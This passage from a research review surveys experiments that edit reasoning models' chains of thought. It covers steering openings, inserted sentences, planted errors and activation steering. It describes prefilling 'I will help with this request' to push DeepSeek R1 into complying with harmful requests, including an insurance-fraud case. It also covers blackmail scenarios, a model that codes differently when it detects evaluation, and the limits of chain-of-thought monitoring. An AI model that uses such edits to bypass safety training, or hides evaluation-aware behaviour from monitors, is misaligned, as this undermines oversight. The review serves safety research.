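2. The reasoning model answers a set of validation questions with each opening, and the software scores the results.
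3. The best openings survive, and a model such as GPT-4o combines their strengths into new ones.
4. The same model rewrites some openings to strengthen or weaken one kind of reasoning behavior.
5. The process repeats from step 2 until the scores are good enough or it reaches a set number of rounds. The researchers then test the winner on held-out questions.

The search targets six behaviors, based on Alan Schoenfeld's account of how people solve math problems: stating the task, planning, recalling knowledge, working step by step, expressing uncertainty, and concluding. Three language models judged whether an opening had changed the intended behavior in R1-Qwen-7B. Openings succeeded more than 80% of the time for planning but only about 50–70% for uncertainty. The judges agreed only moderately.

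The safety results also show the side effects of a badly chosen sentence. Li and colleagues compared their openings with Wu and colleagues' "helpful, respectful, and honest" sentence. The table gives the percentages of harmless requests the models answered, harmful requests they refused, and MATH-500 math problems they solved correctly.

| Model | Opening | Harmless answered | Harmful refused | Math |
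|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | None | 100 | 45.0 | 89.2 |
| | Handwritten | 34.5 | 85.6 | 79.6 |
| | ThinkPilot | 98.0 | 67.5 | 89.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 98.0 | 62.5 | 93.0 |
| | Handwritten | 62.5 | 81.9 | 46.4 |
| | ThinkPilot | 91.5 | 82.5 | 92.8 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | None | 100 | 55.0 | 92.0 |
| | Handwritten | 95.0 | 75.6 | 89.4 |
| | ThinkPilot | 100 | 97.5 | 93.2 |

With the handwritten sentence, R1-Qwen-7B refused about two thirds of the harmless requests, and Qwen3-8B's math score fell by half. The math result is strange because Qwen3-8B still scored 82% when Li and colleagues made it skip its reasoning entirely. Either the sentence did more harm than cutting the reasoning short, or the setup had a problem. The comparison also favors ThinkPilot because its openings were tuned on other questions from the same safety tests.

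Li and colleagues report that ThinkPilot raised R1-Qwen-32B's IFEval score by 6.4 points and that the handwritten method raised it by only 1.7. They got the 1.7 figure by subtracting their own baseline of 75.4% from the 77.1% that Wu and colleagues had reported for the handwritten method. Wu and colleagues had measured a baseline of 70.4%, so the handwritten method gained 6.7 points in their test. These results give little evidence that ThinkPilot's search beats a simple reminder.

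The winning openings don't always mention the user's constraints. In a three-round example with R1-Qwen-7B, the best opening for IFEval tells the model to "just focus on the task and execute confidently". If this sentence helps the model follow instructions, it can't be by repeating them, but it might be by making the model reason less. The paper's template for these openings also places the end-of-reasoning marker directly after the sentence, which would leave no reasoning to steer. The models' long outputs on math problems suggest that they did reason there, but the instruction-following gains may partly come from skipping the reasoning.

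How well inserted sentences shorten reasoning depends on the model. ThinkPilot cut the output of R1-Qwen-1.5B by 34% on four math and science tests and raised its average accuracy from 53.9% to 57.1%. On Qwen3-8B, it cut tokens by 14.5% with no real change in accuracy, while a fixed prompt asking for drafts of at most five words per step cut them by 22% and lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points.

An unsuitable opening can be worse than none. On a test of long conversations, QwQ-32B scored 35.6% without an opening. It scored 47.5% when Li and colleagues limited their search for openings to behaviors common among the best ones, and 30.6% when they limited it to the other behaviors.

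### Insertions at random points

A fixed opening can't respond to what the model writes next. In 2026, researchers compared three ways of editing the reasoning as it develops:

- **Targeted substitution.** The software watches for phrases such as "I should refuse", cuts the text there and inserts a prewritten sentence such as "I will help with this request."
- **Resampling.** The software watches for the same phrases but has the model rewrite the passage until the phrase is gone, with up to ten attempts.
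- **Random insertion.** The software adds the prewritten sentence at random points, about every 150 words on average, whatever the model has just written.

They tried these methods in five settings. In the first, they wanted DeepSeek R1 to comply with harmful requests. In the second, they wanted it to refrain from blackmail, and in the third, to comply when told that its refusals would lead to retraining. In the fourth, a Nemotron model had been trained to write code differently when it noticed signs of an evaluation, and they wanted it to behave as it would in ordinary use. In the fifth, they wanted to keep a model from cheating by using a task's expected outputs.

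Random insertion worked best in most settings. Targeted substitution did best only on cheating, and resampling barely helped, no matter how many times the software could intervene. With the original prompt, no method made R1 comply with harmful requests more than occasionally, because R1 refused almost immediately and left little reasoning to edit.

The researchers then also added steering text to the prompt, choosing the best of several wordings for each setting. Inserting a sentence still improved on this stronger prompt alone, and it now also had some effect on harmful requests. Insertion therefore seems to have an effect beyond that of a good prompt, although here too the model saw more steering text in total.

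Random insertion also used more of the inserted text, so these results don't show that timing is irrelevant. All the methods had the same maximum number of interventions, which random insertion usually reached, but the other two could act only when a listed phrase appeared. In 25 of 30 failures of targeted substitution on harmful requests, the model had expressed its refusal in words that weren't on the list, such as "I should decline this request". A fair test of timing would compare equal numbers of insertions at random and chosen points.

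The researchers also scored only the behavior they wanted to change, so a model that refrained from blackmail but failed to do the rest of its work would count as a success. Repeated insertions also need testing on ordinary tasks, because a single safety sentence affected Qwen3-8B's math score.

### Handwritten or the model's own words?

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, had found nearly the opposite. They gave four reasoning models a blackmail scenario much like the one in the J-space experiment with Sonnet 4.5. Into reasoning that led to blackmail, they inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to hold back. Sentences that were handwritten, or taken from other models or from the same model in a different context, barely changed the blackmail rate. Sentences the model itself generated at that point had much larger effects, in some cases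 eliminating blackmail.

Both studies used the model's own words but selected them differently. Macar and colleagues generated many candidates and kept those with the desired meaning, such as doubt. The later researchers accepted any rewrite that contained none of the listed phrases, and they attribute their weak results to the model expressing the same intention in other words. Kortukov and colleagues' sentence selection is closer to the first approach, since it also picks the candidates most likely to lead to the desired behavior.

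Repetition may explain why handwritten sentences worked in one study and not in the other. In Macar and colleagues' blackmail tests, handwritten sentences changed the model's plan in the text immediately afterward in 65% of cases, and the model's own sentences did so in 67%. Yet the final blackmail rate hardly changed, so the models probably often returned to their original plan. Random insertion instead keeps repeating the message. In one example of targeted substitution, involving a request for advice on insurance fraud, DeepSeek R1 went back to refusing after the first edit and complied only after a second.

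A model has no separate record of who wrote each token, so a handwritten sentence would have the same effect as a generated one with the same words. The advantage of generated sentences has to come from their content, perhaps because they name the people involved or commit to a specific alternative. Macar and colleagues observed that handwritten sentences often fit poorly with the surrounding reasoning, and the models ignored or overwrote them.

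### Can models tell that someone has edited their reasoning?

An edit may lose its effect if the model notices it. In a safety evaluation, a model that suspects tampering could also work out what the evaluators are testing and change its behavior, so the result wouldn't predict how the model behaves outside the evaluation.

*Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight reasoning models: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen3 model with about 235 billion parameters. Each model received a question and a finished chain of thought presented as its own. The researchers had altered half of the chains, either by deleting the chain's second half, replacing the whole chain with another model's, or inserting a sentence about the Amazon rainforest. They warned the model that someone might have changed its reasoning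 and asked whether anyone had.

The models generally did only modestly better than guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. Many results weren't significantly different from guessing, even when half of the reasoning was missing. The models also did no better when they received the first half of a chain and could flag a change while finishing it. Without the warning, they never commented on the changes.

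The models were about as good at judging other models' reasoning as their own. Napa and colleagues infer that the models notice odd text in general rather than recognize their own style. This fits the results of telling the models that a step had been changed and asking them where. On general knowledge questions, the models found the rainforest sentence in 42.5–89.5% of cases but found a deleted or paraphrased step less than 10% of the time.

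Steering sentences are usually relevant to the task, which should make them harder to detect than an off-topic remark about the rainforest. When Napa and colleagues inserted a sentence that was on topic but didn't follow from the reasoning, detection accuracy fell below 50%. However, they describe earlier informal tests by Cywiński and colleagues in which models rarely flagged edits. The models were more likely to notice edits that contradicted instructions or affected a decision, which are often the edits that someone steering a model wants to make.

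A model can also react to an edit without reporting it. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) changed a digit in one step of GPT-OSS-20B's written addition. The next number followed the altered digit only 21% of the time. This rose to 73% when they forced the model to use attention weights recorded during unedited additions, but was 15% with weights recorded during other edited additions. So the model normally seems to shift its attention away from the faulty number. The model could easily check this simple arithmetic error, whereas an inserted sentence like "I should avoid commas" contains no error to correct. Still, the result shows that asking a model whether it noticed an edit can miss an internal response.

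### Access and cost

Restrictions on prefilling mostly limit these methods to open-weight models. Napa and colleagues suspect that the leading commercial models would be best at detecting edits, but the restrictions kept them from testing this. Wu and colleagues warn that letting customers edit a model's reasoning would also help attackers bypass safety training, as the insurance-fraud example shows.

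Inserting a fixed sentence takes almost no extra compute. ThinkPilot has to test many openings to find a good one, but using that opening afterwards takes just as little. Resampling takes a lot of compute every time. Macar and colleagues generated 100 continuations for each sentence when they measured its importance, and they consider their approach better suited to analysis than to live monitoring. Wu and colleagues also tried having a second model revise the reasoning, which took more compute and in most cases worked no better than their fixed sentence.

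### New reasoning or obedience?

If a model avoids commas after an inserted reminder, it makes no practical difference whether it thought about the reminder or simply obeyed it, but this matters when researchers want to know how a model makes a decision. The inserted sentence "I will help with this request" already states the decision, so a model that then helps may only be staying consistent with that sentence. In the evaluation setting, the Nemotron model wrote code as it would in ordinary use after the sentence "So this is clearly deployment, not evaluation" was inserted into its reasoning. This shows that the model accepted the claim, but not that it had reassessed the evidence.

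An edit sometimes changes the reasoning but not the answer. In the other five of the 30 failures on harmful requests, the chain of thought looked fully steered, but the final response didn't follow it. In several such cases, the model completed the task in its reasoning and then told the user that it couldn't help.

Researchers can at least check whether the meaning of an inserted sentence matters by comparing it with sentences of the same length that say something else. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), which tests how literally reasoning models interpret "some" and "or", does this. It inserts a sentence about the speaker's intent at the start of the reasoning or just before the end, and compares it with two controls, one about reasoning carefully and one about strict logical meaning. If all three changed the answers equally, the message about intent couldn't be responsible. Wu and colleagues'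 main tests had no such control. To test whether a model is reasoning or just obeying the inserted sentence, researchers could also insert a reason without a conclusion, such as "The executive's children would be hurt by this", and see whether the model decides against blackmail by itself.

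## Planting errors in the reasoning, and answers settled before it begins

Suppose a model has to judge whether the sentence "Lionel Messi shot a free throw" is plausible. It writes that Messi is a soccer player and that free throws belong to basketball, then answers no. Someone then changes the first step to "Messi is a basketball player" and lets the model continue. If the answer becomes yes, the written reasoning affected it. If the answer stays no, the model must have reached it some other way, perhaps before it wrote anything.

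Experiments have found both outcomes. Most of the text inserted in these experiments is useless or wrong, unlike the reminders and safety sentences discussed above, so the researchers know which answer the model should give despite it.

### Spotting a bad thought and recovering from it

In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) prefilled the start of a model's reasoning with four kinds of text. This is a different team from the one that studied distracting context in math problems. One question in the paper asks for p(8), the value of a polynomial at 8.

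- **Uninformative** text rambles about having found "the answer" and never mentions the question.
- **Irrelevant** text solves a different question, such as one about photosynthesis.
- **Misdirecting** text solves a slightly altered question, such as finding p(6).
- **Incorrect** text works on the right question but gets p(8) = 1/9, when the answer is 3/56.

They used 2,064 questions about math, science and coding, and distilled R1 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. First, they showed the models each text and asked whether it was useful for answering the question. The models mostly recognized the first three kinds as useless, and larger models did so more reliably. They were much worse at recognizing incorrect reasoning, which is harder because it requires checking the solution.

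Yang and colleagues then inserted the same texts into the models' reasoning and let the models continue. Every kind of text lowered accuracy, in the worst case by 92% of its original value. Irrelevant text was among the most harmful, although the large models had recognized it almost perfectly when asked.

The researchers read 30 failures in which the 70-billion-parameter model had received only the first tenth of an irrelevant text. In 28, it kept reasoning about the wrong topic. It rechecked its work in 29 of the 30, but only within the wrong problem. In 30 successes, it identified the mismatch 16 times and guessed correctly five times. In the other nine, its reasoning never recovered, but it solved the right question in its final response.

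With these short irrelevant texts, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest, and two other model families showed a similar pattern. Larger models were more likely to continue in line with the given text. The pattern was weaker with longer texts, which small models also struggled to recover from.

Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the inserted text raised accuracy most for incorrect and full-length misdirecting text, by 15 to 34 percentage points. Even then, accuracy reached at most about half its normal level. Telling the model in the prompt to look out for mistakes made almost no difference.

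Errors inside models are similarly easier to detect than to correct. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that separates a model's correct and incorrect reasoning with an AUC of 0.95. The AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models' stated confidence was nearly the same for correct and incorrect reasoning, at 4.87 and 4.55 out of 5. Yuan and colleagues could not use the internal signal to fix the errors.

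### Disrupting a model's own correct reasoning

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, reached a much more optimistic conclusion. They started with reasoning that the model had written itself and that had led to the correct answer. They cut it off after about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, disrupted it there in one of seven ways, and had the model finish it eight times. They counted a problem as recovered if at least five of the eight answers were correct.

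In one of their problems, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a number 12 less than nine times the original. If the original number is $N$, then $500 + N = 9N - 12$, so $8N = 512$ and $N = 64$. The table shows how they disrupted the reasoning on this problem. The last column gives the median change in reasoning length over nine models, across all the math problems and excluding the inserted text.

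| Intervention | Example | Change in length |
|---|---|---|
| Correct step from another model | The new number is 500 + 10a + b | +6% |
| Paraphrase of all the reasoning so far | The same steps in more formal language | −37% |
| Random characters | A step that has become unreadable | +18% |
| Wikipedia text | A passage about slavery and the Constitution | +158% |
| Wrong step | The new number is 500 + N, which is 12 less than 9N | +16% |
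| False fact | Nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the new number | +20% |
| Start of unrelated reasoning | How bias gets into machine learning models | +35% |

Most models recovered from nearly all the disruptions. When the disruption came 30% of the way through the reasoning, QwQ-32B recovered on 99.3% of problems, R1-Distill-Llama-8B on 94.0%, and the smallest model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on 65.3%. Some of the smallest model's failures may have little to do with the disruption, because some of its original correct answers could have been lucky. Earlier disruptions generally did more harm.

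Recovery depends mainly on which model continues the reasoning. When QwQ-32B took over disrupted reasoning from the smallest model, it recovered on 97.1% of problems. The smallest model recovered on 67.1% when it took over from QwQ-32B. Strong models also recovered from repeated errors. QwQ-32B still answered 99.1% of logic problems correctly after five planted wrong steps, with some of its own reasoning between them. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 63% after one wrong step to 46% after five.

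The "wrong step" in the table is correct, since it matches the problem statement. This is only one example, but if the model that wrote the wrong steps often produced correct ones instead, the recovery rates for that intervention are too high.

The average increase in length after Wikipedia text is 229%, well above the median, because two models wrote more than seven times as much as before. One of these, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote about five times as much even after a correct step, so most of its increase probably comes from how the experiment restarted it. The other models still wrote at least 53% more after Wikipedia text. The added length hardly depended on when the text appeared.

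von Recum and colleagues think that expressions of doubt drive recovery. After the passage about slavery, one model wrote "Wait, hold on" and returned to its two-digit number. In undisturbed reasoning, about 15% of sentences express doubt. The share rises after most interventions and returns to normal within about five sentences. After a paraphrase it is only about 8%, and paraphrasing also lowered accuracy more consistently than any other intervention.

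The paraphrase may have removed the doubt that helps a model catch mistakes. But it also rewrites all the reasoning so far, while the other interventions change only one step. A language model judged 2–8% of the paraphrases not equivalent to the original, so lost content could explain some of the errors. Adding "Wait" after an early paraphrase raised recovery on logic problems by only three points.

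### Why the two studies disagree

Four of the same R1 models appear in both studies, so the models can't explain the difference. The main reason is probably how much good reasoning the model had to return to. In von Recum and colleagues' experiment, the model had already written at least a tenth of a correct solution before it was disrupted. Yang and colleagues inserted their text at the start, before the model had written anything about the real question. Their full-length insertions also end with a final answer, which gives the model little reason to continue.

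Von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that every model had solved, while Yang and colleagues included problems the models often failed even without interference. For the incorrect texts, Yang and colleagues used only problems that a small model had got wrong at least once in five attempts, which leaves out many of the easiest.

von Recum and colleagues' own data support this explanation. The condition most like Yang and colleagues' is unrelated reasoning inserted after 10% of the chain. There, adding "Wait" raised recovery on logic problems by 20.5 points on average. Since recovery can't exceed 100%, it must have been below 80% without the "Wait". The same addition gained 6.7 points when the unrelated reasoning came at 90%, and no more than 3.2 after any other kind of disruption.

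The effect of size is harder to reconcile, since larger models generally recovered better in the later study. But unrelated reasoning was particularly disruptive for EXAONE-Deep-32B, one of the largest models that study tested.

von Recum and colleagues call the earlier design less realistic and closer to an attack on the prompt, because it doesn't use the model's own reasoning. That seems fair for errors that arise in the middle of a solution. It doesn't make the earlier result wrong, though, and someone who can prefill the reasoning could create exactly that situation.

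### Removing failed attempts

If models have trouble leaving a bad line of reasoning, deleting it may work better than telling them to reconsider. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) tested this on failed branches, which are approaches a model tries and abandons. They took 80 chains of thought from DeepSeek R1 and 160 from GPT-OSS-120B, all ending in wrong answers to competition math problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet marked where the failed branches began and ended.

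The researchers cut each chain off right after a failed branch and had the model write eight continuations. They repeated this with the branch deleted, and again with a short summary in its place. The table shows the percentage of continuations that reached the correct answer.

| Model | Branch | Kept | Deleted | Summarized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | First | 20.9 | 29.4 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Last | 9.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
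| GPT-OSS-120B | First | 28.1 | 36.4 | 29.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Last | 16.5 | 27.3 | 25.2 |

Deleting the abandoned branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points, so these branches still affected what came next even after the model had moved on. Similarly, with rewritten prompts, removing a misleading remark worked better than leaving it beside a cleaned-up version.

However, all the chains had led to wrong answers, so almost any part of them is more likely than usual to contain something harmful. Deleting a branch also returns the model to an earlier point, where less of the reasoning is fixed. Feng and colleagues didn't test deleting equally long stretches of successful reasoning, a comparison that would show how much of the gain is specific to failed branches.

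The summaries are a partial control, because they keep the information that an approach failed but drop the long text. They preserved most of the gain in three of the four comparisons, which suggests that much of the harm comes from the text of the failed attempt rather than the information that it failed. The exception is GPT-OSS-120B's first failed branch, where the summary gained only 1.5 points.

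The experiment also used chains that the researchers already knew had failed. In ordinary use nobody knows in advance whether a chain will fail, and an abandoned attempt in a successful chain might contain something the model needs later.

### When the answer comes first

A model that answers correctly after its reasoning is corrupted may have either repaired the reasoning or ignored it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models often answer correctly despite planted errors. To distinguish the two possibilities, the researchers hide the question while the model writes its final answer, so the model can use only the corrupted reasoning.

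In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for the answer inside the model before it had written any reasoning. They tested five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, which were trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length. The models answered yes-or-no questions in four tasks, such as whether a sentence contains an anachronism or whether a statement about sports is plausible.

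For each task, Cox and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. The direction $w$ is the average of these vectors before yes answers minus their average before no answers, a difference of averages like the one in COMPASS. The probe predicts the answer to a new question from the cosine similarity between the question's vector and $w$. The table gives the range over the five models. The second column shows how many points reasoning adds to accuracy, and the last two show how often a correct answer changed when the researchers replaced the reasoning with "..." or with a version that implied the opposite answer.

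| Task | Gain from reasoning | Probe AUC | Changed, reasoning removed | Changed, reasoning misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | −10 to +12 | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social norms | −1 to +3 | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | +7 to +11 | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0 to +24 | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probe predicts the answer almost perfectly for anachronisms and social norms, where reasoning adds little on average. The probe does worst on logical deduction, where the models seem to work out more of the answer as they write.

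The removal test is harder to interpret. Gemma 2 9B changed 52% of its correct sports answers when "..." replaced its reasoning. But it scored 78% on the whole task when asked to answer without reasoning, so the "..." itself probably disrupted its answers. Each of these figures comes from only 50 answers.

The last column shows that misleading reasoning can change an answer even when that answer could be predicted before the reasoning began. On anachronisms, the models rarely needed their reasoning, yet a misleading version of it changed most of their answers.

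### Steering toward the other answer

Cox and colleagues then used the same direction to change answers. They added $\alpha w$ to the residual stream at every token the model generated, with $\alpha$ positive to push toward yes and negative to push toward no. On questions the model had answered correctly, they steered it toward the wrong answer.

In every combination of model and task, this flipped answers more often than a random direction of the same length at right angles to $w$. The comparison matters because a strong push in a random direction also flipped answers, in many cases about half, as one would expect from a model reduced to guessing between two options. The difference was largest in the two bigger models, which random directions disturbed less.

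In the Messi question, steering toward yes made the model write that "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and conclude that the sentence was plausible. Someone might plant the same false step in the reasoning, but here the model produced it itself. Cox and colleagues call it confabulation when a model states false premises that support its answer.

Sometimes the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow. In one question, limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, and the model had to judge whether "Limes is the cheapest" was plausible. The steered model repeated that limes were the cheapest but answered that the statement was implausible.

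Neither of the two patterns the researchers emphasize was the most common. In a random sample of 200 steered answers, a language model classified 47 as confabulation, 40 as true premises with a conclusion that didn't follow, and 108 as false premises with a conclusion that didn't follow. This last kind became more common with stronger steering and looks more like general damage than a defense of a chosen answer.

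Alternatively, the steering may have produced the confabulated answers by changing the reasoning. Pushing toward "plausible" might make the model more inclined to write that Messi and free throws belong together, and the answer would then follow from what it wrote. This explanation fits the lime example less well, because the reasoning there stayed correct. But the steering continued while the model wrote its answer, so it may have made "no" a more likely word at that point. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the final answer. Their method also leaves the prompt's vectors unchanged, so it never edits the early answer that the probe reads.

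### Do reasoning models decide in advance?

The effect nearly disappeared in GPT-OSS-20B, the one reasoning model Cox and colleagues tried. The probe did much worse on every task except anachronisms, and steering hardly changed any answers, even on that task. They suggest that reasoning models settle more of their answers while they reason.

The result was different when a reasoning model had to decide whether to call a tool, meaning a function that a piece of software offers it. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found that a probe predicted this decision with an AUC above 0.90 on two benchmarks, before Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B had written any reasoning.

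At the strongest setting, steering toward a tool call flipped 53–62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions and 21–79% of GLM-Z1-9B's, depending on the benchmark. Steering away from a tool call flipped 26–49% of Qwen3-4B's decisions and 11–58% of GLM-Z1-9B's. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions.

In one example, the user asks Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, the model responds that it can't play music. With steering, its reasoning includes the mismatch between the tool and the request, but still concludes that the right response is to set the volume to 100. When steering produced a tool call, the reasoning often justified it with invented facts or invented details of the request.

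The probe may be detecting how well the tools fit the request rather than a decision. In these benchmarks, whether to call a tool depends largely on that fit, which the model can assess while it reads the prompt. The steering results show that the direction affects the choice, but not that the choice was final before the reasoning began. Qwen3-4B was easier to steer with reasoning switched on. On one benchmark, steering toward a tool call flipped 62% of decisions with reasoning and 29% without. Reasoning that only justified an earlier choice shouldn't make that choice easier to change, though a longer response also gives the steering more tokens to act on.

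### What decides between the two cases

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested whether a problem's difficulty determines how much the written steps matter. They took problems that a model had solved, put an error into one step, removed everything after it and let the model continue. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model followed the error to a wrong answer.

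| Model | Grade-school math | General knowledge | Hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9 | 22.3 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 | 62.8 | 65.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1 | 2.7 | 16.8 |

Gemma and Llama followed errors much more often on the tasks they found harder. The reasoning model followed them less often than the other two on general knowledge and hard reasoning, but slightly more often than Gemma on grade-school math. Errors planted near the beginning harmed Gemma more often (33.5% of cases) than those planted near the end (22.5%), which agrees with von Recum and colleagues.

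The figures for hard reasoning are probably too high, because the scoring missed some correct answers. In a random sample, human raters put Gemma's rate at 24% instead of 44%. That was still higher than the 15% they found for general knowledge and the 0% for grade-school math.

Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains to difficulty, but the kind of error also matters. On a hard arithmetic task, Gemma followed a changed number 64.5% of the time but a misleading sentence only 18.6% of the time. Changed numbers had much less effect on logic and counting tasks in the same benchmark, where the numbers often had nothing to do with the solution. To have much effect, a planted error therefore has to change something that the rest of the solution uses.

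Suppose the reasoning on the two-digit puzzle has reached $500 + N = 9N - 12$, and someone plants $8N = 488$ as the next line instead of $8N = 512$. A model that relies on this line gets 61. A model that can solve the equation internally may ignore the line and write 64. Or the model may get 61, try it in the original question and find that 561 isn't 12 less than 549. The written step has the most effect on a model that needs it and can't check it.

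The Messi question requires only two remembered facts and a comparison, which a model can probably manage before it writes anything. Removing the reasoning might then leave the answer unchanged, but the model could still follow false reasoning. In the anachronism results, models followed misleading reasoning in most cases even though they could usually answer without any. Gemma, however, ignored nearly all the errors planted in grade-school math.

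The most likely reason is the amount of misleading text. Cox and colleagues replaced the whole chain with an argument for the wrong answer, while Jia and Mu changed one step and left the correct steps before it. Similarly, Yang and colleagues inserted long passages, while von Recum and colleagues disrupted single steps. So the effect of removing the written steps seems to depend on whether the task needs them. The effect of replacing them with errors also depends on how much correct reasoning remains and whether the model goes back to check the question.

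This is a problem for anyone who monitors a model by reading its chain of thought. On easy questions, the text may have no effect on the answer, whether or not it contains errors. Jia and Mu point out that the text is more informative on hard questions, but there the model is also more likely to carry an error through to its answer, so a monitor has to catch the error before the model acts on the result.
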